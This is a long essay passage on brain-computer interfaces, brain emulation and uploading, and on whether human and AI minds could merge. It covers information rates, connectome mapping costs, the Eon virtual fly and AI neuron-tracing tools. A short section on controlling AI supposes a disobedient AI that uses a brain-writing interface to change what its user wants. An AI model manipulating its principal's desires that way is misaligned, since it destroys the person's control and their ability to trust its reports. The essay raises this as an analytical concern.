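Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reject Musk's claim that fingers limit how fast people can communicate with computers. They estimate how many different actions a person could choose between in a given time, take the logarithm to get bits, and divide by the time. They ignore differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. By this measure, a skilled typist produces ten bits per second.

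The rate hardly changes when the task requires little movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a champion who studies it for 5.5 seconds takes in 65 bits, or about 12 per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 per second. The eye's light-sensitive cells can transmit more than a billion bits per second, but the brain discards nearly all of them.

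If people think at about ten bits per second, a faster connection to a computer would transmit little more. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain will communicate with a computer at about that rate, and suggest he use a telephone instead. They think people feel they have much more to express because they could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, though they will have only one.

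Ten bits per second is a rough figure. Zheng and Meister's own list includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech across 17 languages. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (2021), Lam and Zénon found that the rate rises with difficulty when people follow a moving target, which is evidence against a single fixed limit. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but added that unconscious processes such as walking might show much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). The implant maker Paradromics objects that deciding whether a picture shows a cat or a dog counts as one bit, even though the person sees the whole scene in colour.

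These criticisms raise the number or widen what it should include, but they don't give Musk the enormous increase he wants. Even at 50 bits per second, Ana's deliberate messages would fit through a modem from the 1950s. Jiang leaves open whether the body holds back a faster inner stream of plans and meanings. The estimates can't rule this out, because they all come from people using their ordinary bodies. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

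Implants may still need many electrodes. Jiang explains that a simple intention is spread across much noisy activity, so a device may have to record far more than ten bits per second to recover ten useful ones. Zheng and Meister had dismissed retinal implants as a failure and suggested that a computer describe the scene aloud instead. Patients with the Prima retinal implant have since read letters and even pages of books, so sending the brain a richer signal has brought a real gain.

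The estimated limit applies to what a person can choose to express, but the corpus callosum also carries signals that nobody chooses. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of a single cortical neuron at about ten bits per second, so the callosum's 200 million fibres could carry about two billion. A similar link between Ana's and Ben's brains might let them share information that neither could put into words.

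But the pair might get less done. Working separately, they can make twenty bits' worth of choices per second. If a direct link left them with one stream of attention, as Sotala and Valpola expected, they might manage only ten between them.

Ben also couldn't simply download Ana's skills. Jiang gives the example of a pianist, whose skill lies in how her brain, hands, ears and instrument work together. Copying the activity in her cortex into another person's would help only if it happened to suit that person's fingers and way of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might shorten the practice needed, but it wouldn't replace it. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could write facts and concepts into a brain directly.

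### Keeping pace with AI, and controlling it

Musk's case can be set out as follows.

1. AI will think much faster than people.
2. People who can only talk or type will be too slow to take part in what it does.
3. A fast interface would remove this limit.
4. People with interfaces could therefore keep pace with AI and have a say in the future.

The ten-bit estimate is a reason to doubt the third step. But suppose the interface works and Ana plus her AI can solve any problem as fast as an AI alone. It still doesn't follow that Ana has a say. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, gives a simple model of why. It assumes that whatever makes a decision truly Ana's own has to happen in her brain. Let H be her brain's capacity and F the information it exchanges with the machine. The amount she can genuinely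 consent to, C, increases with both:

C = g(H, F), where F can't be greater than H.

C can therefore never exceed g(H, H), however fast the machine is. If Ana can consider two decisions a minute and the AI makes a thousand a minute on her behalf, she considers 0.2 per cent of them. If the AI becomes ten times faster, her share falls to 0.02 per cent.

Kurzweil could reject the assumption by arguing that the AI has become part of Ana, so its decisions are hers. But this keeps her in control only by changing what counts as Ana. Kitamura's own remedy is to add living brain tissue grown from stem cells. This would raise H, but a larger addition would also pose a greater risk to her identity. It is unclear from the model why new tissue grown in a dish would count as Ana's brain when a chip would not.

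A better reply is that control doesn't require approving every decision. A company director can control thousands of employees by setting aims, checking some of their work and dismissing anyone who ignores her. Ana could treat her AI the same way, but only if it follows her instructions and reports honestly, and an interface can't guarantee either. If the AI is obedient, she can direct it with a few spoken words, so the interface adds little to her control. If it isn't, a connection that writes to her brain gives it a way to change what she wants, which could destroy her control.

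Zheng and Meister expect roads to be rebuilt one day for machines that think at thousands of bits per second, and advise people to keep off them, as snails should keep off motorways. A brain-computer interface would not help people much on such roads if it improved their communication but not their speed of thought.

### Surgery, pressure and ownership

Some objections are medical and apply even if the AI is perfectly loyal. Hodak himself calls implants "very serious brain surgeries" and finds it hard to imagine healthy thirty-year-olds having them soon. Electrodes can damage tissue, and scars can weaken their signals over the years. Genetic changes to neurons are permanent, so his company prefers to add new cells that can die without killing the patient's own.

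Many people who oppose enhancement do not object to treatment. Jiang strongly supports better implants for paralysis, blindness, epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, but regards complete mind reading and instant skills as a different and much harder goal. Zheng and Meister are more sceptical of implants, even as treatment, because most paralysed people can hear and speak, and so could direct a robot by voice without an operation. They accept, though, that implants could greatly help people who are losing their speech.

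The distinction between treatment and enhancement may not last. Sumner Norman, another Merge Labs founder, says the technologies that restore lost functions "are the same technologies that eventually create new functions if people want them". Merge Labs and Subsense both plan to start with patients and then expand to the general public. A safe device that needs no surgery would remove the medical objection, but it would also make refusing harder, because Ana's employer might well expect her to wear a cap even though it could hardly ask her to have brain surgery.

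Ana would also depend on whoever supplied the device. Companies that made earlier retinal implants went out of business and left patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Losing an artificial part of one's memory would be worse. The supplier might also have its own interests. OpenAI sells AI, has invested in an interface for reaching it, and expects AI to "interpret intent" from noisy brain signals. The software's guesses about what Ana wants could be biased towards what its owner sells, and she might find this hard to notice. Torres's question about who owns the computers that run digital minds therefore also applies to devices in living brains.

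### Privacy of thought

Jiang compares an advanced interface to a side-channel probe, a device that extracts a computer's secrets from by-products such as its power use. The interface might detect a word Ana has decided not to say, or an emotion she hasn't noticed. Designers could require her to confirm each message before it leaves the device, which would protect her but slow the link to the speed at which she can confirm messages.

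A few laws now cover such recordings. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. Colorado and California have since added neural data to the sensitive information that their privacy laws protect. These rules restrict what companies may do with recorded brain data, and were not written for a link between two people.

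*Multi-Person Brain-To-Brain Interfaces* (Hildt, 2019) raised questions about autonomy and informed consent in networks like BrainNet. BrainNet's volunteers could agree in advance because they knew they would send only a yes or a no. If Ana opened a much richer link to Ben, she could not know beforehand which thoughts would pass through it. Ben would still remember those thoughts even if a court made a company delete her recordings.

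## Scanning and running human brains, from one person to everyone, 2008 to 2026

Uploading, the other route to merging, would require engineers to copy Ana's brain in enough detail for the copy to work. In 2008 the Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, that listed eleven levels of detail for modeling a brain, from large-scale modules down to quantum effects. Most participants in the workshop behind it expected to need a middle level, such as a network of individual neurons that send each other electrical pulses, perhaps with some of the chemistry inside each cell. They could not test this guess, because a worm was the only animal whose wiring had been completely mapped.

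Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguished emulation, which reproduces a brain's causal workings, from simulation, which only has to match its outputs. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues keep this distinction in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. Suppose Ana learned to swim in a cold lake, but her diary never mentions it. If a friend asked the model how she learned, it would probably invent a plausible story, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. An emulation of Ana would remember the lake, or report that it remembered nothing if she had forgotten.

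The 2025 report divides brain emulation into recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect, and using both kinds of data to build models, which would ideally have a body. Researchers can now record about a hundred times as much neural activity at once as they could in 2008. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm and costs about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

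The report's web version, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets a minimum standard. A model must include nearly all of a brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of their connections, distinguish types of cell and run on the timescale at which neurons fire. It doesn't have to learn. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons asks for more, including hormones and wiring that changes with activity, and writes that no existing model meets all his requirements.

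### Worm, fish, fly, mouse and human

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Activity recorded at once | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, for about ten individuals | About half the neurons | Simple crawling |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 to 140,000 | Draft of the whole brain | About 80% of the brain | Eye movements, following moving patterns |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete, for both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons | Feeding, grooming |
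| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons | Parts of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Tiny regions, in patients | All the neurons, with guessed wiring |

Critics of brain emulation often point out that researchers published the wiring of the worm C. elegans in 1986, yet nobody has built a model that behaves like a whole worm. Schons replies that worms are unusually hard to record because the head swings by nearly twice its own width every second and the body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

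Besides the poor recordings, the wiring map itself has limits. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of them. Signals often took routes the wiring didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't directly connected to. If a complete map of the worm's 300 neurons can't predict where signals go, Ana's engineers will need more than a map of her brain.

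Collecting wiring and activity from the same animal is one way to find out what else researchers need. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* does this for a six-day-old zebrafish with about 140,000 neurons. Researchers at Janelia, Harvard and Google recorded its brain while it behaved, then preserved, sliced and imaged the same brain. Software traced the neurons, and people are correcting the result, a job of about 35 person-years. Once researchers know what each neuron did and how it was connected, they can test whether the wiring would have predicted the activity. They need a way to make that prediction for larger brains, where nobody can record every neuron.

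The best combined data on a mouse brain's activity and wiring cover a cubic millimetre. Researchers showed a mouse video clips while recording its visual cortex, then mapped more than half a billion connections in the tissue (Princeton University, 2025). E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops mapping methods, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $300 million and human proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks that, with better tracing software and coloured labels for neurons, the whole brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million.

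Schons thinks the closest anyone has come to a model of a human brain is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University. It included all 86 billion neurons and ran on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of normal speed. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its members and gave each neuron about 600 connections, which Schons says is a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation shows that a computer can run a network of that size, but it provides little evidence that the network resembles the scanned brain, because an MRI scan can't show individual connections.

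The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists co-wrote the 2025 report, says that researchers expect complete fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years and a human one in a few decades. Schons guesses that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but adds that it could take 20 to 50 years longer and cost ten times as much. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model on brain data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about whether the plan is useful or feasible. A model that only learns to predict brain recordings would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, however accurate its predictions.

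### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly's brain, and released a video in which a simulated fly walks towards food, stops to clean off some dust and eats. The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest than the announcement. The simulation repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

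1. When something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The activity spreads through a model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, based on a real fly's wiring.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into instructions such as turning or feeding.
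4. A virtual body with 87 joints carries out the instructions, which changes what the fly senses next.

The wiring matters in the second step. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the brain model is simple. Every neuron has the same properties, and the strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by one constant, which the modellers found by trial and error. Even so, when they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies fairly well.

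The link to the body is much cruder. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, but Eon's simulation uses only a handful. Eon's engineers manually set how strongly each one affects the body. The leg movements come from separate controllers that learned to imitate walking flies. Eon calls the activity in the simulated fly's visual system somewhat "decorative", since it barely affects what the fly does. Hunger and learning are largely missing.

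Two weeks after the announcement, a team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton published a simulation of a fly's body controlled by a worm's wiring. The team had trained a network to translate the worm's commands into movements of the fly's legs, and the simulated fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes other neuroscientists who suspect that a randomly wired brain could do the same. Walking is therefore very weak evidence that a model reproduces a fly's brain. The objection is weaker against the sugar response, which the brain model produced before it had a body. But to show how much the real wiring contributes, Eon would have to compare its fly with one whose brain wiring was scrambled. Philip Shiu, the company's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, told The Transmitter that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly".

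A better link to the body may now be possible. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues 2026), published in September 2026, maps the wiring of a male fly's brain together with its nerve cord, which corresponds to our spinal cord. The map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, more neurons than any earlier complete map (Januszewski and Jain 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). Members of the public soon had the virtual fly playing video games. Mineault found that in most of these demonstrations the wiring didn't matter, because a trained program around it was playing the game. The creator of one said it had learned a single song and couldn't play others.

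### Uploading one person

Suppose Ana wants to be the first person to upload. Engineers would need to see details of about 15 nanometres throughout her brain, and no existing method can show them while she is alive. MRI blurs together everything smaller than about a tenth of a millimetre, which is several thousand times too coarse, and microscopes that can show single cells in living tissue reach only about a millimetre deep. Ana would have to choose destructive uploading, which Chalmers said he would hesitate to undergo.

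Technicians preserve Ana's brain with chemicals that fix every cell in place. They can then cut it into tens of millions of sections, each about 30 nanometres thick, and photograph them with electron microscopes. Or they can cut it into about 1.2 million cubes, each a millimetre wide, and soak them in a gel that swells in water. If each cube grows to sixteen times its original width, her brain expands from 1.2 litres to about 4,900, and the technicians can see its synapses with ordinary light microscopes.

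Imaging would take an enormous number of machines. The table gives the number of years one microscope would need, which is also the number of microscopes needed to finish in one year.

| Method | Microscope-years for one human brain | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopes | 190,000 | $100 billion |
| Expansion, with the microscopes used so far | 900,000 | |
| Expansion, with much faster microscopes | 16,000 | $4 billion |

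The last row is a projection. The fast microscopes exist, but nobody has yet used them at the resolution needed to trace every neuron. Expansion also lets technicians stain the tissue to show which proteins each synapse contains, whereas electron microscopes show a synapse's shape but very little of its chemistry. But if the stains missed an important protein, the team couldn't stain the brain again, because it would be gone. A careful team would first scan several whole mice and check that the resulting models worked.

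The images would fill about a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes. Software would have to extract a few million gigabytes of useful information from them and trace 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. In an earlier sample of human cortex, experts spent about three and a half hours correcting the tracing of each neuron. At that rate, Ana's brain would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working full time for a year, so the project depends on AI that makes very few mistakes. Schons calculates that to map a human brain for a billion dollars, the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron.

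The engineers now have a map, but they still have to work out what each part does. Recording Ana's neurons while she was alive would have helped, but Schons estimates that a full recording would need 17 trillion measurements a second, and current methods manage about 20 million in a mouse. The engineers would instead have to predict each cell's behaviour from its shape, its chemistry and what they had learned from animals. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people, so they would model a human brain in general rather than Ana's in particular.

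Running the model takes less calculation than one might expect, but a great deal of memory. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so a program can update each synapse only when a signal arrives, instead of updating every synapse 10,000 times a second. It must still keep the state of every synapse in memory. At 20 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses need 3.4 million gigabytes. An H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, holds 80 gigabytes, so Ana's model needs about 40,000 of them. If engineers could leave out her weakest synapses without changing how she thinks, 20,000 or even 10,000 chips might be enough, but nobody has tested this on a detailed model of a brain. Schons estimates a similar number, 20,000, for a model with much simpler neurons.

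Renting 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs $40,000 an hour. They could probably run Ana at up to five times normal speed. The program runs in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. At five times normal speed, they have 20 microseconds for each step, and computing the neurons alone takes about 11. At ten times normal speed, they have only 10 microseconds, which is too short.

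These costs matter for the argument that competition would favour merged minds, because Hanson's contract lawyer multiplies only if her copies are cheap to run. A senior professional today costs about $200 an hour. An upload would cost 200 times as much per hour of work at normal speed, and still 40 times as much at five times normal speed. Copies could not spread through the economy until those costs fell a long way.

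### Why learning is harder than wiring

A scan of Ben's brain captures the state of his synapses at one moment, but the engineers also need the rules for how those synapses change. Similarly, a photograph of one of his chess games would show where every piece stood, but not how the pieces move.

Some of these rules are well understood. Neuroscientists have tested equations for how a neuron responds to its inputs over a few milliseconds. They also have reasonable models of how a synapse briefly strengthens or weakens after heavy use. Lasting changes in strength take minutes or hours, and connections form and disappear over days or weeks. Researchers know much less about these slower changes, which depend on which genes are active and which proteins the cell makes.

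The rules by which synapses change are hard to study because the methods that show a synapse in full detail destroy it, so researchers can photograph it before or after a change, but not both. They can grow neurons in a dish, stimulate some and measure them at different times, though these neurons may not behave as they do in a brain. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed. If people differ mainly in their wiring and much less in the rules that change it, the cost may not recur for every upload.

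Small errors in these rules could matter a lot. Modest changes in brain chemistry can alter mood and learning, even though people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak. Benzodiazepines, a common type of sedative, make it harder to form memories, as do a few nights without sleep. An upload of Ana with slightly wrong rules might be recognisably her but act as though she had been taking a strong drug for months.

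The easiest way to avoid this problem is to leave learning out and keep every long-term connection as it was in the scan, as most current models do. Such an upload might behave plausibly for a few seconds or minutes, because the activity already in a network can sustain a thought for that long. But once that activity died down, it would leave no memory behind. If Ben told this version of Ana that he was getting married, she might be delighted, but an hour later she would have forgotten.

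People with severe amnesia also forget what they heard an hour ago, and we rightly regard them as the same people they were. But they usually keep some ability to learn, and many can pick up new skills without remembering the lessons. The frozen Ana could not get used to her new body or tire of a joke. In Parfit's terms, each hour of her existence would be psychologically connected to the Ana who was scanned, but hardly at all to the hours before and after it, so she would be more like a series of brief continuations of the scanned Ana than one continuing person.

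Freezing the connections would also rule out most kinds of merging. A programmer could wire the frozen Ana to a frozen Ben, but neither could learn what the other's signals meant, a process Sotala and Valpola expected to take months. Ana and Ben could not acquire shared memories either. Two uploads therefore need accurate rules for learning to form a lasting link, and need them even more to become a single mind.

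### Everyone in one machine

If one person could be uploaded, people might want to put everyone in the same machine. This is the shared hardware sense of "one structure", which requires the least of the minds involved. The calculation that follows is multiplication based on today's chips, and nobody has proposed it as a plan.

Running eight billion people at 20,000 H100 chips each would take 1.6 × 10¹⁴ chips. The world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 equals perhaps 40 million H100s, enough to run 2,000 people. It would have to double about 22 times to run everyone.

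Each H100 uses up to 700 watts, so the machine would use about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ watts. That is roughly two thirds of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and more than 30,000 times the electricity people now use. Nearly all of it would end up as heat. If the power came from a source other than sunlight, such as nuclear fusion, the Earth would have to radiate almost twice as much heat as it does now. It would become tens of degrees hotter, which would harm anyone who had chosen not to upload.

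More efficient computers would change the result completely, as the next table shows.

| Power for each mind | Power for eight billion | Compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million watts (20,000 H100s) | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ watts | Two thirds of the sunlight reaching Earth |
| 14,000 watts (a thousandfold improvement) | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ watts | About 30 times the world's electricity use |
| 20 watts (a living brain) | 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts | About 5% of the world's electricity use |

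Human brains already run eight billion minds on the power in the last row, so no law of physics prevents a machine from doing the same. But engineers would have to improve on the H100 by a factor of 700,000 to match the brain.

Scanning might be an even bigger obstacle. At $4 billion per person, scanning everyone would cost more than a quarter of a million years of the world's current economic output. If people were uploaded only when they died, about 60 million would need scanning each year, which would take around a trillion fast microscopes. The price would surely fall with practice, but it would have to fall by a factor of many thousands before anyone but the very rich could afford uploading.

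Once two people can run on computers, linking their minds would take little extra hardware. Ana's chips would move about 10 million gigabytes between memory and processors every second. A link between her and Ben with the capacity of a corpus callosum could carry about two billion bits a second, roughly one 40-millionth as much. The hard part would be working out what to send.

### How large can one mind be?

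A machine big enough for everyone also has to cope with the time signals take to cross it. Sandberg worked on this problem in a 1999 paper on "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers as large as planets. Suppose a mind runs s times as fast as a living brain, its signals travel at speed v, and it can tolerate a delay that feels like t seconds. A signal takes d/v seconds to cross a distance d, and to the mind this feels s times as long. The delay is tolerable only if sd/v is no more than t, so the mind can be at most about

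d = vt/s

across. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 2 × 10⁸ metres per second. A signal takes very roughly 10 milliseconds to pass from one half of the human brain to the other, so that is a reasonable delay for the parts of one mind. For two people in conversation, a second would do.

| Speed compared with a living brain | Width of one mind (10 milliseconds) | Distance for conversation (1 second) |
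|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 km | 200,000 km |
| 1,000 | 2 km | 200 km |
| 1,000,000 | 2 m | 200 m |

Today's chips could hardly run Ana at ten times normal speed, so they would limit her speed long before the fibre did. Most people who hope for faster minds imagine much better computers, but even then signals could not travel faster than light.

The machine for everyone would produce too much heat to be compact. If each chip took up ten litres with its cooling and cables, all of them would fill a cube about 12 kilometres wide, and each square metre of the cube's surface would have to shed about twice as much heat as a square metre of the Sun's surface does. Engineers would have to spread the chips out, perhaps over the whole planet or through space. A single mind as wide as the Earth could then think at only about a sixth of human speed before its internal delays exceeded 10 milliseconds.

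Eight billion separate minds would not have this problem. Ana's 20,000 chips would fit in a room about six metres wide, so her signals would travel only a short distance and she could think quickly even with Ben on another continent. A large machine can therefore hold many fast minds more easily than one fast mind. The same limit would put a single mind at a disadvantage in a competitive economy, because its separate rivals could reach decisions sooner.

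Someone who wanted a single mind could reply that it need not work like a human one, because its parts could think quickly on their own and combine their conclusions more slowly. But if the parts ran a thousand times faster than a brain and were on opposite sides of the Earth, each would do more than a minute's worth of human thinking before it received a signal from the other. That would be more like a group of linked minds than a single mind with one stream of attention. The parts could still share the same aims, as the members of Shulman's superorganisms do, because copies who already agree don't have to consult each other about everything.

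Bernal suspected that distances in space would keep his compound minds from combining into one. Faster thinking has the same effect as greater distance. If Ana and Ben ran at a million times human speed on opposite sides of the Earth, a message between them would seem to take more than a day, too long for a normal conversation.

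## What kind of AI a merger would need

Correcting the map of Ana's brain by hand would take 150 million people a year, so uploading her requires AI even before her mind can be joined to Ben's. In a merger, AI could be a tool that traces neurons and decodes brain signals, a researcher that works out how to upload and connect minds, the host in which the joined minds run, or the custodian that looks after them. As of December 2026, the tools exist but are unfinished, and AI that could do the research may be close, but nobody has a suitable host or custodian.

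### Tools for tracing neurons

Tracing software follows each neuron through a stack of images, and it can mistakenly cut one neuron into fragments (a split error) or fuse two neurons into one (a merge error). With a merge error, a cell that responds to cold on Ana's skin and a cell that moves her foot might appear in her map as a single cell. Experts correct both kinds of error by hand, and Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, call this the most time-consuming step that remains.

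Google's PATHFINDER system joins fragments into whole neurons and scores how plausible their shapes are. On mouse axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals, it makes about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier system. Januszewski and Rieger used 1,795 checked axons to train a second model that generates artificial ones, which experts could not tell from real fragments. Adding these to PATHFINDER's training data cut its errors by another 4.4 per cent, which would save 157 person-years of correction on a whole mouse brain. If correction time is proportional to the number of errors, about 3,400 person-years would remain. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, so at the same rate correction would take roughly four million person-years, which is far fewer than 150 million but still far too many.

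Other models make the corrections themselves. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a system that examined a million loose fragments from the male fly's nervous system. Its developers accepted 200,000 of the joins it proposed without checking each one, which saved about four person-years on a job that can take 50 to 100. In *ConnectomeBench2* (2026), Brown, Farkas and colleagues trained a model on more than 700,000 expert decisions about mouse, human, zebrafish and fly neurons. It matched human accuracy at correcting split errors and identifying merge errors.

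General-purpose AI is much worse at this work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on mouse and fly images in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*. Without examples, the models scored 57 to 73 per cent at finding errors, where guessing gives 50. A smaller model that the team trained on experts' decisions scored 95 per cent on split errors and 91 per cent on merge errors across all four species. Newer general models may do better, but for now good training examples seem to matter more than general intelligence.

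Even 95 per cent accuracy is not enough for a human brain. According to Li and colleagues, one map of a fly's brain took about three million corrections, or roughly 21 per neuron. If human neurons needed as many, a model that made 5 per cent of these decisions wrongly would leave about 90 billion mistakes in Ana's map, around one for every neuron. People could check only the decisions with low confidence scores. Brown and colleagues found that their model's scores were reliable on tissue like its training data, though they become less reliable on unfamiliar tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues describe molecular barcodes that might also help by marking each neuron, so software can match its fragments without following every twist between them.

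### Tools for decoding brain signals

Devices that decode attempted speech now work outside the laboratory. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) reports on Casey Harrell, whose ALS has made his speech very hard to understand. Over nearly two years, he used an implant with 256 electrodes at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers' help. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute. The decoder got over 99 per cent of words right in controlled tests, and Harrell rated 92 per cent of his decoded sentences as accurate or mostly correct. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* adds that he could correct the text by moving a cursor.

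Decoding without surgery is less accurate. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* describes Brain2Qwerty v2, which measures magnetic fields outside the skull to reconstruct sentences volunteers are typing. It gets 39 per cent of words wrong on average. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) points out that the system needs a room-sized scanner, doesn't work in real time and learns from typing, which its intended users can't do.

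Brain2Qwerty's mistakes show a risk of linking minds. Its language model turns the decoder's rough guesses into fluent sentences. This reduces the share of wrong words from 55 to 39 per cent but raises the share of wrong letters from 28 to 31 per cent, because the model can write a fluent sentence that the brain signal doesn't support. One volunteer typed "cars are not allowed on this road" and the output was "had she not fallen down the stairs". Harrell can see a mistake on his screen and correct it. But if a similar system carried thoughts from Ana to Ben, he might receive a clear thought that she had never had, without either of them knowing.

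### AI that does the research

Even with better decoding, somebody will still have to discover how synapses change and how to translate Ana's memories for Ben. AI can do only part of such research so far. Meta's team asked three agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 to improve Brain2Qwerty. Given a narrow goal, the agents found changes that lowered the error rate for every participant, but on an open-ended task they rewrote so much code that most of their computing jobs crashed.

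AI has taken on more research since then. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

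Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a panel's median dates of 2050 and 2047 for AI that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is a broader milestone than replacing AI researchers, and the panel answered in April and May, before much of the year's progress.

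These forecasts are mostly about work that AI can do on computers. Uploading also requires work on cells and tissue. Suppose an AI better than any human scientist arrived tomorrow and had unlimited money to upload Ana. It could design experiments and write tracing software very quickly, but it would still have to wait for three things:

1. Laboratories would have to grow neurons to measure how their synapses change. The neurons take one to three months to mature.
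2. Engineers would have to scan whole mice, run the resulting models and check their behaviour. Each round might take two months, and they might want to repeat the process with monkeys.
3. Technicians would have to preserve, cut, stain and scan a human brain. The chemistry takes several weeks however many people share the work, and the scan could take a year. With four times as many microscopes it could take three months.

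Most of these steps have to happen in order. There is little point in testing a mouse model before its learning rules work, and scanning Ana before the mouse tests succeed would risk destroying her brain for nothing. The project might take six months if everything worked the first time, but at least a year is more likely. Some checks also take as long as the behaviour they test. For example, testing whether an emulated mouse forgets a maze over a month as a living mouse does requires watching a living mouse for a month.

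The AI might shorten the work on learning rules by simulating synapses molecule by molecule. Each simulated measurement now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, but better algorithms could reduce that. The AI could not replace the scan with a simulation, because much of what makes Ana different from other people exists only in her brain. If the AI Futures Project is right, the first upload could therefore arrive around the end of this decade instead of in the late 2040s, when Schons expects it, but the AI would still come before the upload.

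### What could hold the merged minds?

An emulated brain is the host most likely to preserve Ana, because engineers can copy parts of her brain without knowing exactly what each part contributes. But an emulation keeps the brain's inefficiencies, and hers would need about 20,000 chips. Engineers could try to train a smaller neural network to imitate it. Imitating her reactions over the next few seconds might take fairly little compute. Imitating how her beliefs change over years might require running the full emulation through years of experience just to produce training data. If the emulation is conscious, someone would have to live through those years to train the smaller network, which might only match Ana's behaviour without working as her mind does.

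An exocortex would let Ana start with her living brain. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter expected this arrangement to be temporary, because the growing artificial part would eventually make the biological part superfluous. He called this "a gradual way of getting sucked into the inside world", where the "inside world" is the society of software minds. What remained of Ana would then depend on how much the exocortex had learned from her brain before it took over, and nobody has built an exocortex that learns this way.

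The third possible host is an AI that doesn't work like a brain but has absorbed a person's memories. This would be the easiest to build, because capable AI already exists and could study Ana's diaries, messages and recordings. But these records contain very little information. If her actions carry ten bits per second, the rate Zheng and Meister estimated, then everything she does in 80 years of sixteen-hour days comes to about two gigabytes, while the state of her synapses takes up more than three million gigabytes.

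The comparison exaggerates the gap, since many synaptic details may not matter. The AI also already has a great deal of information about people in general, so it might need only what distinguishes Ana from everyone else. But no record of her behaviour contains a memory that never affected anything she said or did. Brain recordings could add some information. Harrell's 3,800 hours are by far the largest recording of one person's brain at the level of single neurons, according to one of his researchers, quoted by UC Davis Health. But they come from an area that coordinates speech, so they probably contain much more about how Harrell forms words than about his childhood.

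An AI that absorbed both Ana's and Ben's records would be a single mind in the sense that it had one store of memory and one set of aims, but it might not contain Ana or Ben. It could know about their lives without having lived them, like a biographer who has read two people's diaries, and its aims would come mainly from its developers.

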